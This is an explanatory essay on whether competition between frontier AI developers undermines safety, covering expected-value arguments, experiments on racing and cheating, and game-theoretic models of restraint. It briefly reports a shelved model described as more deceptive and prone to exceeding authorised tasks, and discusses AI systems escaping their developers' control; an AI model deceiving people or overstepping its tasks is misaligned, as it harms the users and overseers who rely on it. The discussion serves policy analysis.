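|---|---|---|
| Customers have the model sooner | 0 | +$20 billion |
| Profit moves from the rival | +$10 billion | 0 |
| Disaster becomes more likely | −$1 billion | −$50 billion |
| Total | +$9 billion | −$30 billion |

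The $10 billion adds nothing to society's total because the rival loses what the developer gains. The public gains nothing from the rival's loss, unlike in the bakeries' price war, where most of the bakeries' losses went to buyers as lower prices and the extra loaves made society better off.

The early release breaks even for society if it adds 0.04 percentage points of risk, since a 0.04 percent chance of a $50 trillion loss offsets a $20 billion gain, while the developer breaks even at one percentage point. The developer would therefore profit from taking up to 25 times as much risk as society should accept, even if it estimated the risk correctly and cared about its own survival.

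### The case against the market's permission

A developer might defend the early release by pointing out that companies take business from each other all the time. The reply to this defence is an argument with four premises:

1. The market permits a company to harm its rivals only by methods that leave other people better off overall.
2. When a developer gets ahead by cutting safety work, most of its gain comes from its rivals, and the public gets only an earlier release.
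3. The added danger to the public outweighs the benefit of the earlier release.
4. The market does not reward safety enough to stop developers from getting ahead in this way.

Therefore, a developer that gets ahead by cutting safety work cannot justify it on the grounds that market competition permits it. This conclusion would still follow without premise 4, but it would have little practical use, because if customers and employees abandoned every developer that cut safety work, no developer would get ahead by doing it.

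**Competition spreads power.** The first premise could be too narrow if "better off" means only cheaper and better products. Competition also keeps any one company from gaining too much power, which may matter more for AI than for bread. If one developer controlled by far the most capable AI, everyone else might depend on its goodwill. Having several strong competitors could therefore be worth some of the extra danger of a race. Fudenberg and Koh note critics' related complaint that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies.

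Spreading power is a good reason to want several developers, but a weaker reason to let them skip tests, because three well-tested models spread power as well as three poorly tested ones. The race may even concentrate power if developers hurry because the winner will leave everyone else behind. Safety can still conflict with having many developers. Thorough testing is expensive and may drive out smaller companies, and in Gan's main scenario, having two developers instead of three lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent. A society that wants many developers may have to supervise each one more closely.

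**Delay means lost lives and slower growth.** An earlier release may be worth far more to the public than the second premise suggests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that he began his career as a biologist hoping to treat diseases that had affected his family, and moved to AI because he thought it would speed up that work. Someone who dies during the six months of extra testing can't benefit from a cure that arrives afterwards.

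In the example, if each life counts as $10 million, a loss of $50 trillion is equivalent to five million deaths, and the added risk of 0.1 percentage points is equivalent to 5,000 expected deaths, or $50 billion. If the early release would also save 4,000 lives, its benefits would rise from $20 billion to $60 billion, which is $10 billion more than the expected loss. The benefits could be larger if releasing one model early also brought forward every later advance.

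That is a serious objection to long delays, but a developer should not count the benefits of AI in general as benefits of its own early release. If a rival's comparable model is due in two weeks, releasing early helps patients at most two weeks sooner. A developer that believes its model will save thousands of lives could also offer it first to hospitals and medical researchers while testing continues. If a disaster would also set medicine back, those losses should be counted in the $50 trillion.

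The limit on serious harm to people who have not agreed to a risk also applies, but it is less decisive here than in the case of the racing delivery vans, because people endangered by AI could also benefit from faster cures and might accept some danger in return. They seem much less likely to accept danger that a few months of testing would remove, when most of the reward for skipping the tests goes to one company.

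**The size of the risk is in dispute.** Nobody can measure a change of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of an unprecedented disaster. If the true figure is 0.01 percentage points, the third premise fails, because the expected loss is $5 billion and society gains $15 billion from the early release. A critic could add that the same argument would let anyone block any product by imagining a tiny chance of an enormous loss.

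Disagreement among experts does not by itself make the early release acceptable. If half of them put the added risk at 0.2 points and half at zero, and we cannot tell who is right, the average is still 0.1. Society would at least break even only if the more worried experts had at most a one in five chance of being right. The developer is also poorly placed to settle the disagreement in its own favour, because it profits from a low estimate and has skipped some of the work that would have tested it.

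Anyone making this argument should have to explain how the harm would come about and why the skipped work would make it less likely. Otherwise the argument could be used to block every product, and delay may have drawbacks without protecting anyone. Choi and colleagues show that early release can be useful when tests reveal little, because companies learn from real use. But they assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe product after the first year and prevent further harm. That assumption is reasonable for many faults, but much less so for an AI system that has escaped its developer's control.

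### Amodei's race to the top

The fourth premise would be false if developers could win by being safer. Amodei thinks that to some extent they can. In what he calls a race to the top, one company adopts a responsible practice, which puts others at a disadvantage if they don't follow. This is different from trying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

His main example is hiring. Many people have joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. When a candidate accepts an offer, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He reports that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Anthropic can also publish its safety techniques, which makes them easier for rivals to adopt.

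At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Amodei gave the example of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, under which the company measures dangerous capabilities as its models grow and applies stricter protections when those capabilities reach certain levels. He said that Anthropic was the first company to release such a policy and that the others followed within months.

The timing fits his account, but Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that regulatory pressure could also have led rival companies to adopt similar policies. And a policy can weaken after rivals have copied it. An article on the AI Now Institute site reports that Anthropic later loosened its safety pledge to compete with other AI companies.

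The mechanism should work best when the people a company wants to attract can see the practice, care about it and have somewhere else to go. Expert researchers often meet these conditions. They are scarce, they can ask detailed questions at an interview, and several companies want to hire them. But what they say may be misleading. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic might praise a practice that mattered little to their decision.

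Customers are likely to reward protections that benefit them, such as a model that does not leak their documents. They have less reason to pay for protections that mostly benefit strangers, and they may be unable to tell whether a developer tested thoroughly for dangers to others or only published an impressive report. Competition therefore gives developers the least incentive to protect the public, whose safety is the main concern.

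A visible policy is also easier to copy than a six-month delay, because a rival can publish a similar document without losing customers but may lose its lead if it releases late. Amodei told the same audience that Anthropic had held back an early model just before ChatGPT came out, with what he called "real commercial consequences".

Amodei accepts that competition can also drive a race to the bottom. He says the race to the top works better for the company in the lead, but that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz is more critical. He argues that Anthropic encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, which is not worth it if even the best safety practices are inadequate. Amodei's answer includes legislation, with required risk assessments, outside testing and limits on speed, which suggests that he does not expect pressure from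 recruits and customers to be enough.

So the race to the top weakens the fourth premise without refuting it. It gives developers a reason to adopt some safety practices they might otherwise neglect, but much less reason to do safety work that is slow, expensive and invisible from outside.

### What developers may still do to each other

Under this argument, most competition between frontier developers remains permissible. A developer may cut its prices, hire away a rival's best engineers and build a far better model, even if the rival goes bankrupt as a result. These methods give customers something better or cheaper, and the losses fall on investors who chose to risk their money.

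A developer may also try to be first. If it finishes early because it has better chips or a cleverer training method, it has not gained its lead by making anyone less safe. Funding faster ways to test would be an especially good use of the prize money.

But a developer can complete every planned test and still cut safety, by building models faster than anyone can work out which tests they need. In Gan's model, developers never reduce the share of computing power they spend on safety, but racing is still dangerous because capabilities advance before safety researchers have had time to learn how to control them. When Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the developers respond by racing faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 percent.

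## What the evidence shows about competition and safety

Models of racing developers rely on assumed payoffs, so they cannot show whether real people cut safety when a rival is close. Researchers cannot repeat AI development without rivals to compare the results, so they have studied smaller contests instead.

### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired strangers online and asked them to play rival companies in a technology race. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split them.

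Unsafe choices also earned more points in every round, but a player who made them and then won or tied the race could lose all their points. The chance of this was the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, a player in the 60 percent group who made the unsafe choice in half the rounds and won or tied had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. Players who lost the race did not face this risk and kept the few points they had earned.

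A little unsafe play could greatly raise a player's score, even in the 90 percent group. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses safe. A player who also always chooses safe ties and gets 59 points. A player who chooses unsafe just once wins the whole prize, with a 10 percent chance of losing it, and can expect 99 points. But if both players choose unsafe every time, they tie and each can expect about 7 points.

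After the first round, the 340 people who finished the experiment chose the unsafe option about 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent of the time in each of the 60 and 90 percent groups. Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, but they found no difference. Nor did people's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, predict unsafe play as they had expected.

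The rival's last move was a much better predictor. In one version of the analysis, a player with a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafe after the rival played safe would have about a 70 percent chance after the rival played unsafe. Other versions give a smaller effect. In the kind of analysis that Domingos and Han had planned in advance, the effect narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance.

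The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe. This result is barely significant if the analysis accounts for each player's first move (p = 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold), and not significant otherwise (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen unsafe and the rival safe, the pattern seems to reverse, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to choose unsafe again.

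Domingos and Han found these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so other researchers need to check whether they recur in new experiments. Two players also influence each other throughout a race, which makes it hard to tell whether one move caused the next. Everyone in the experiment had a rival, and without a comparison group of people who developed the technology alone, nobody can tell how much of the unsafe play came from competition rather than the extra points.

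The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk. When strangers' lives are at stake, people might be more careful than when they could lose £2 of their own, or less careful because someone else would bear the loss. The experiment can't show which, but it suggests that people respond to what a rival does even when the danger to themselves stays the same. If developers behave similarly, a hurried release by one of them could make the others' models less safe too.

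### Forty-five ways to ask the same question

A single experiment's result may depend on details that its designers could easily have chosen differently. To find out how much this matters, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, invited independent teams to design experiments on whether competition makes people behave less morally. They then ran 45 of the designs with about 18,000 participants in all.

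Across all the designs, competition made behaviour slightly worse, but the results varied between designs by much more than chance would explain. If each team had run only its own experiment, one could have reported considerable harm and another, with an equally sensible design, none. Huber and colleagues therefore advise against drawing strong conclusions from a few designs and recommend collecting much more data across many designs.

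This is a good reason not to treat the £2 race as a measure of how strongly competition affects safety, and it also counts against the view that competition always corrupts people. A small average effect could still matter in AI, where one bad decision might harm a great many people, but the stakes in the experiments were far lower.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares language models that played Domingos and Han's game with the human players. The table shows how often the models and the humans chose the unsafe option in the first five rounds.

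| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

People also varied much more than most of the models did, which the averages don't show. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play. People used all eleven, while nearly all of the two Claude models' games fell into two, both of which began with a safe move from each side. Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe move almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, whereas people changed their behaviour only a little.

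When the researchers' instructions described the company's executive as someone who enjoys risk rather than avoids it, the models' share of unsafe choices was 50 to 98 percentage points higher. The human players' attitudes to risk had almost no connection with how they played.

However, the models may not have understood the game. The researchers gave a comprehension test to a different and fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a round changed the players' positions only 22 percent of the time. A model with the same weakness might choose "safe" because the word sounds good, without weighing the prize against the danger.

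So these results are a poor guide to what the people running AI companies would do. They are more relevant to a company that lets AI agents make some of its decisions, since a few words about taking risks could change how those agents behave. They also show that a race does not force every player to act the same way. With the same rules and prize, one model chose the unsafe option about five times as often as another.

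### Garages that pass dirty cars

Companies have much more to lose than £2, and their customers sometimes want them to break the rules. In New York State, private garages test cars' exhaust systems. The owner wants the car to pass, and the people who breathe its exhaust have no say in which garage the owner picks. The state fixes the price of the test, so a garage cannot attract customers by charging less. If it fails a car, it may lose years of repair work, because the owner is 11 percent less likely to return the following year.

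Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. They counted each garage's competitors within a fifth of a mile and compared pass rates, allowing for each car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Because only 7 percent of cars fail, this means that roughly one more car passes out of every hundred that should have failed. The first nearby competitor had about three times the average effect.

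Bennett and colleagues did not watch any mechanics cheat. They inferred it from where the effect appeared.

| Cars or garages | Change in pass rate per extra competitor |
|---|---|
| Cars built 1996–2000 | +0.25 points |
| Cars built from 2001 | about 0 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 points |
| Luxury cars | about 0 |
| Established garages | +0.07 points |
| Garages in their first year | +0.29 points |
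| Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles | no increase |

The difference between older and newer cars comes from a detail of the test. A mechanic can hide a fault by wiping the car's computer memory, but the computer then has to repeat several self-checks while the car is driven. Older cars could pass with two of these checks unfinished and newer cars with only one, so faults were harder to hide on newer cars. Competition seems to have led garages to cheat on the older cars, where cheating was easier.

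The other rows suggest that garages cheated to keep customers. Owners of luxury cars are less likely to switch garages, so passing their cars wins less business. A city garage that tests only police cars has no customers to lose. New garages, which often go out of business within two years and cannot offer a low introductory price, responded most strongly to nearby competitors.

The garage evidence tells us more about companies than the £2 race does, because it covers real businesses over several years and the harm falls on outsiders. The garages cheated even though the state was checking them. In 2010 it audited every garage at least once, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. But each garage added only a little pollution, and none could cause a catastrophe. An AI developer might be more careful because a disaster could destroy it, or less careful because no regulator has a reliable test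 for the danger.

### When competition makes people safer

Garages with many competitors were no more lenient with newer cars, even though the owners of those cars also wanted them to pass. A stricter test apparently prevented the harm while leaving competition in place. If the same holds for AI, a safety test that developers cannot easily cheat on would let them keep competing on everything else.

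Competition can also improve safety directly when customers want it. Bennett and colleagues mention health outcomes among the kinds of quality that can suffer when companies do not have to worry about losing customers. Patients want to survive their operations, so a hospital with a good record can attract patients from one with a bad record. Garages that test exhausts also give their customers what they want, but drivers get little benefit from an honest test.

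Frontier AI resembles both cases. A hospital buying an AI model will care whether it gives dangerous medical advice but has little reason to pay more for safeguards that protect only strangers.

Research on carmakers is mixed. Less competition may protect the public, but it may also let rivals agree to benefit themselves at the public's expense. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes mathematical models, based on measurements of cars' real emissions, in which fiercer competition led to more cheating. But three German carmakers also polluted more by cooperating. They agreed to limit the size of the tanks holding a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust, because larger tanks would have taken up boot space that buyers valued.

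### Scientists in a hurry

The garages were competing for customers, but none gained anything by being first. Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, often do gain, because several teams may be studying the same protein and the first to publish gets most of the credit. Other scientists can then objectively measure how well the published structure fits the experimental data.

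In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used a public database of these structures to compare important proteins with less important ones. They estimated a protein's importance from what scientists knew before starting work on it, such as its type and how many papers already discussed it. Teams working on the most important proteins were 60 percent more likely to be in a race. They finished more than two months sooner, and their structures were about 0.7 standard deviations worse.

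Important proteins might be harder to study, which could explain the lower quality without any racing. To test this, Hill and Stein looked at a group of federally funded laboratories whose job was to map a wide variety of proteins, and which cared less about publishing first. Quality fell by less in these laboratories than in the others, whereas difficulty alone should have lowered it equally in both. From this comparison, they estimate that competition made teams finish important structures more than four months sooner and lowered the structures' quality by 0.4 standard deviations, enough to put an otherwise average structure behind about 65 percent of the rest.

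They also ran an experiment with 309 structural biologists. Each was asked to imagine a promising project and was randomly told either that another team was probably working on the same thing or that nobody was. Those with a likely rival expected to spend 11 months on the project, compared with 17 months for the rest. The group with a rival planned to skip only a few more checks, which lowered an index of careful work by about 3 percent. In a larger survey of several other sciences, researchers in every field said they would finish sooner if they had a rival, and in most fields they also planned fewer checks.

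People may act differently in a laboratory than they say they would in a survey. But the survey and the database have different weaknesses, and both suggest that scientists rush when they fear a rival. Of the evidence in these studies, Hill and Stein's is the closest to the race between AI developers, because in both cases competitors gain from being early and save time by working less carefully.

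Competitors may fear losing a race more than the loss justifies. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that scientists who publish first get more attention but not all the rewards. Teams that came second were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish at all. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025) that scientists "think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not". An AI company that overestimates the harm from a three-month delay could likewise skip tests to protect a lead worth very little.

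Later teams also repaired much of the damage by producing better versions of many rushed structures, which closed about three quarters of the gap in quality. This was expensive, because improving a structure usually means repeating the whole experiment. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. A developer can often repair a faulty model in the same way, by releasing a better one, but that would not undo the harm if the first model had already helped someone start an epidemic.

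### What AI developers have done under pressure

AI companies have financial incentives to hurry. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations, which they could justify only by continuing to improve their models. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, AI companies' share prices fell in September 2026 after the heads of several leading developers called for slower progress. These incentives do not prove that any company skipped a test, and companies rarely disclose skipped tests.

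Some of what happens inside AI companies becomes public. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside testers only days to examine some of its newest models, down from months previously. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

Both accounts could be true. The number of days spent on testing does not show whether OpenAI had learned to test equally well in less time or had stopped looking for some dangers. An outsider would need to know which tests the company had dropped, what the automated ones could detect and whether testers had time to follow up on worrying results.

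In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

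This is hard to reconcile with the claim that competition makes restraint impossible, because OpenAI had strong rivals and still gave up a release it had already scheduled. Earlier that month, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety concerns would also delay the company's sale of shares. Postponing the sale does not by itself make any model safer, but it may spare OpenAI some pressure from new shareholders to release models quickly.

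The decision is limited evidence that OpenAI was concerned for the public. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is dangerous to outsiders, but it is also a bad product, so the decision served customers as well as the public. It would be stronger evidence if the model had worked perfectly for customers and endangered only other people. OpenAI also made the decision when AI safety was in the news and an accident would have been especially embarrassing.

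Counting cases like these would not show how often competition overrides safety. A company has good reason to publicise a delay that makes it look responsible and to keep quiet about a test it shortened. But journalists may hear about the worst decisions from unhappy employees and never learn of the many times a team took an extra week without argument.

Even a company that has shown restraint may not keep it up. Anthropic, which held back an early model before ChatGPT appeared, later loosened its safety pledge to compete. OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 shows that a developer can give up a planned release. Nobody yet knows whether it would accept losing a year while its customers bought a better model from a rival.

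## The assurance problem between rival developers

A developer might be willing to accept a year's delay if its rivals did too, but not if it were the only one. It would then face an assurance problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, it would race even if it were certain that its rivals would hold back.

### Hobbes, Sen and Rawls

Thomas Hobbes described the assurance problem in the chapter *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts* of *Leviathan* (1651). He imagines two people without a government who have each promised to do something for the other later. The one who goes first "has no assurance the other will perform after", because words are too weak to restrain ambition and greed. Any reasonable suspicion therefore cancels the agreement, unless some power can force both of them to keep it.

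Hobbes adds that suspicion excuses breaking a promise only if it comes from something that happened after the promise. If a developer promises three months of testing while knowing that its rivals are ambitious, it cannot later give their ambition as its reason for stopping early. It would need new grounds for suspicion, such as a rival dismissing its testers.

The economist Amartya Sen named the assurance problem in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967), while studying how much a society should save. As Hammond explains in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (2008), Sen compared two games with many players. The isolation paradox is a many-player version of the prisoner's dilemma. In the assurance problem, each player prefers to cooperate if all the others do, but not if even one of them doesn't.

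This condition is hard to meet when there are several rivals. If a developer thinks each of its four rivals is 90 percent likely to hold back, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all four hold back is only about 66 percent.

John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, used Sen's distinction to explain why even fair-minded citizens need a government to collect taxes. People first have to find an arrangement that leaves everyone better off than if each chose alone. They then need assurance that others are keeping to it, because even people who are willing to pay their share will normally do so only if others pay too. Rawls thought the penalties for not paying could be mild in a just society and might never be used, but people would still need to know they existed.

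Rawls also points out that the two prisoners would have no dilemma if each knew that both were committed to justice. A developer's concern for the public could similarly change the game, but its rivals would have to know about that concern before they could rely on it.

### Changing one payoff

In the earlier table, a developer that raced while its rival held back got 5. Suppose the race could end in a disaster that would also destroy the winner, and this danger lowers the expected payoff from racing alone to 3. The other payoffs stay the same, and the developer's payoff is listed first.

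| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Developer races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the rival holds back, the developer now gets 4 by also holding back and 3 by racing. If the rival races, the developer still does better by racing, which gets it 2 instead of 0. Both companies holding back is therefore stable, because neither can gain by changing its choice alone. Both racing is stable for the same reason, even though each company would prefer that both hold back.

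The developer's best choice depends on *p*, the probability that its rival will hold back. Holding back gives it 4 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, or 4*p* on average. Racing gives it 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better when

4*p* > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 2/3.

If a developer thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to hold back, its expected payoff is 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from racing, so it races. At 75 percent, the expected payoffs are 3 and 2.75, so it holds back. In the original prisoner's dilemma, it would race whatever the probability.

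A promise does little to raise *p*, because a company that has decided to race still gains by persuading its rival to hold back. Its payoff is 3 if it races alone and 2 if both race, so it has a reason to make the same promise as an honest company.

### The case for a trust dilemma

Most debate about which game describes the AI race concerns countries. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks) would be an assurance problem, which they call a trust dilemma.

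People who argue for racing to build superintelligence assume that the first country to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage, and that countries care above all about their own survival. If both are true, racing is extremely dangerous even for the country in front. Its rival might attack its data centres before it could finish. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge might be able to overthrow their own government. A country that believed this would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and would race only if it expected its rival to.

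In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative figures, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is better whenever the chance that the rival will also hold back is greater than one in nine. This threshold is much lower than two thirds because cooperation is worth so much more. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement could work even if inspections were far from perfect.

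They also show how a country that fears disaster could still choose to race. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of a system it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build the system. Better evidence about China's plans could reverse that decision without any change in American values.

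*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a country's own interest. In its model, two countries each choose whether to pause or race, and a system built by a racing country has a 15 percent chance of escaping control. The result depends mainly on how bad a loss of control would be compared with the benefit of winning safely.

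The formulas give three outcomes for two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all race, when capability is a fairly reliable guide to who will win. If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both countries race. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between these figures, they face an assurance problem.

When one country is well ahead, a fourth outcome is possible, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. The leader pauses because it fears disaster and can probably win anyway, while the weaker country races because it sees a chance to overtake.

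Roussel and colleagues accept that there seems to be little room for a moratorium at present, but argue that fear of losing control is growing, citing warnings from researchers, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. This evidence shows that more people are worried, but not that any government thinks a disaster would be several times as bad as winning would be good. They also assume in their model that both countries know how bad a disaster would be, and suggest that different beliefs about this could change the result.

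### Why a shared disaster may not stop the race

According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), even the prospect of an enormous disaster may not affect the decision to race. The disaster would hurt everyone equally, so the harm appears in every player's payoff and cancels out when a player compares waiting with going ahead. The decision then depends on the fear that a rival will get there first.

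Suppose a race lowers each company's payoff in the table by 2 on average through the risk of disaster, whoever is racing. If the rival races, the developer now gets −2 by holding back and 0 by racing. Both payoffs are 2 lower than before, so racing is still better by 2 points and the threshold is still two thirds.

But the cost cancels only when the danger is the same whatever the developer does. If the rival holds back, only the developer can cause a disaster, so the whole cost counts against racing. If the rival races, a second racer may still add to the danger. If it adds another expected loss of 1 for each company, the threshold falls to one half. If it adds more than 2, the developer should hold back even when its rival races. The argument is therefore strongest for a company that is sure someone else will build the dangerous system anyway.

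Disagreement about the risk is a more serious problem. Suppose each company gets 4 if both hold back and 5 if it races alone, but loses 5 if there is a disaster. A developer that thinks racing has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster expects to lose 2, so racing alone is worth 3 to it and it would rather hold back with its rival. But if the rival puts the chance at 10 percent, it expects to lose only 0.5, so racing alone is worth 4.5 to it. The rival will race in any case, and a developer that knows this will race too, so one company that doubts the risk is enough to start a race the other did not want.

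The incentive to break an agreement also depends on the size of the prize. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers an agreement between countries when the chance of disaster is at least 10 percent and winning is worth at most one and a half times as much as cooperating. Breaking the agreement is then worthwhile only for a country with at least about a 74 percent chance of winning. By the same calculation, a 22 percent chance would be enough if winning were worth five times as much as cooperating. A small developer that hopes to become the most valuable company in the world may value winning this highly.

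### How companies differ from countries

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) identifies three dangers for countries: a rival could overtake them, the race could lead to war, or people could lose control of AI. Companies share the first and third dangers, but they do not normally go to war with each other, so they lack one of the main reasons Katzke and Futerman give for holding back. A company that loses the race may go bankrupt, but its staff can find other jobs and its investors may own shares in the winner.

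A company may also care less about a disaster than a country would. A company that cares only about profit mainly counts the loss of its own business, whereas a government that cares about its citizens would count their deaths. The company's investors may plan to sell their shares before the danger arrives. Executives have a much stronger reason to hold back if they believe the disaster is likely to kill their own families.

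In one respect, however, the problem should be easier for companies than for countries. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between countries could change their payoffs when survival is at stake. A government can fine companies or close them down, which can give them the common power that Hobbes thought necessary. This works better among American companies than between them and their Chinese rivals, because American and Chinese developers do not share a government.

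### Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing

In the tables, each company chooses once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies instead choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a pause to top speed. A company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

Meanwhile, a safety threshold rises at a steady rate as researchers learn to control more capable systems and institutions prepare for them. There is no danger while both companies stay at or below the threshold. Once the leading company goes above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk grows as the leader gets farther above it. A disaster would end both companies' profits for good. Because the threshold keeps rising, the companies can avoid the danger without stopping for good by pacing, which means advancing only as fast as the threshold rises.

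Suppose safety advances at half the companies' top speed. If they race for a year from the threshold, they must then pause for a year while safety catches up. They remain in danger during the pause because their existing models are still too capable to be safe.

An illustrative case shows when two rival companies would choose to pace themselves by developing at half speed. Full-speed development raises a company's own profits by 40 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 20 percent. Each company's profits grow by 20 percent a year if both race and by 10 percent if both develop at half speed. Pacing together costs each company 10 percentage points of growth. Slowing down alone costs a company 20 points, because its rival continues at full speed. For simplicity, the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold.

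| Yearly risk above the threshold | What the companies can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Only racing |
| 10–20% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 20% | Only pacing |

(These are continuous rates, so 20 percent means about an 18 percent chance of disaster over a full year.)

When the risk of disaster is below 10 percent, the companies value the extra growth more than avoiding disaster, so they would race even if they trusted each other completely. Between 10 and 20 percent, both would rather slow down together than race, but neither gains by slowing down alone, so they face an assurance problem. Above 20 percent, a company in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

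In the middle range, the gain from racing can be small. Fudenberg and Koh give an example of a leader whose rival always races. If the leader keeps to the safety threshold until the rival catches up and then races too, its future profits are worth only about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. A company that cares only about profit would still race, but a modest concern for the public could change its decision.

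Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because the companies give up less growth by waiting for it. If safety advanced at three quarters of top speed in the same example, the boundaries would fall from 10 and 20 percent to 5 and 10 percent. Patience also helps when the risk grows with distance, because the worst danger comes later in the race. But if companies start when safety is already far behind, they would have to give up so much growth waiting for it that even those willing to pace from the threshold will race instead.

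### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

Two companies can hold to a shared limit on their pace if each threatens to race when the other breaks it. The threat works best when they detect violations quickly, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where a new model stays secret until its release. If that delay is six months and safety advances at half the speed of a racing company, one company could race for six months before its rival noticed, gaining a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. The rival could then start racing too, but it would not catch up.

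In the illustrative case, companies discount future profits by 25 percent a year. If the yearly risk is 11 percent, they can keep pacing only if the delay is at most about eight months. At 15 percent, they could tolerate a delay of about four years, because a race would be much more dangerous for the company that started it. Secrecy therefore matters most when the companies only slightly prefer pacing.

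This seems to conflict with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding that a race is safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. But the teams in their model choose only once, so knowing that a rival is close can tempt them to take more risks and cannot help them enforce an agreement. Companies that can respond to each other can use the information for enforcement, but they may be safer telling rivals whether they have kept to a limit than exactly how capable their models are.

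Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two companies, and both know how large the risk is and where the safety threshold lies. Developing AI costs them nothing, and safety advances at the same rate whatever they do. Real developers do much of the safety research themselves, so they could use a slowdown to make safety advance faster, or waste it by moving their safety researchers to other work.

The model leaves out harm to outsiders, so its boundaries don't show what is safe for the public. At a yearly risk of 8 percent in the example, both companies would be content to race, so even complete trust between them would not protect the people they endanger.

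### Why restraint should be visible

What a willing developer needs therefore depends on which game its rival is playing. If the rival would race even against a company that held back, someone has to compel it or change its incentives. If the rival would hold back when confident that others were doing the same, credible information may be enough. This supports an argument that a developer should make its restraint visible:

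1. A developer should hold back when this would protect the public and its rivals would do the same.
2. Some of its rivals would hold back if they were confident that it was doing so.
3. It can give them that confidence at a reasonable cost.
4. If a company should do its part in keeping the public safe, it should also take reasonable steps to help others do theirs.

Therefore, a developer should let its rivals see that it is holding back.

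The fourth premise is familiar from driving. Someone who means to stop at a junction should brake early enough for other drivers to notice. A driver who stops at the last moment has given way, but may still cause an accident because the others had to guess what the driver would do.

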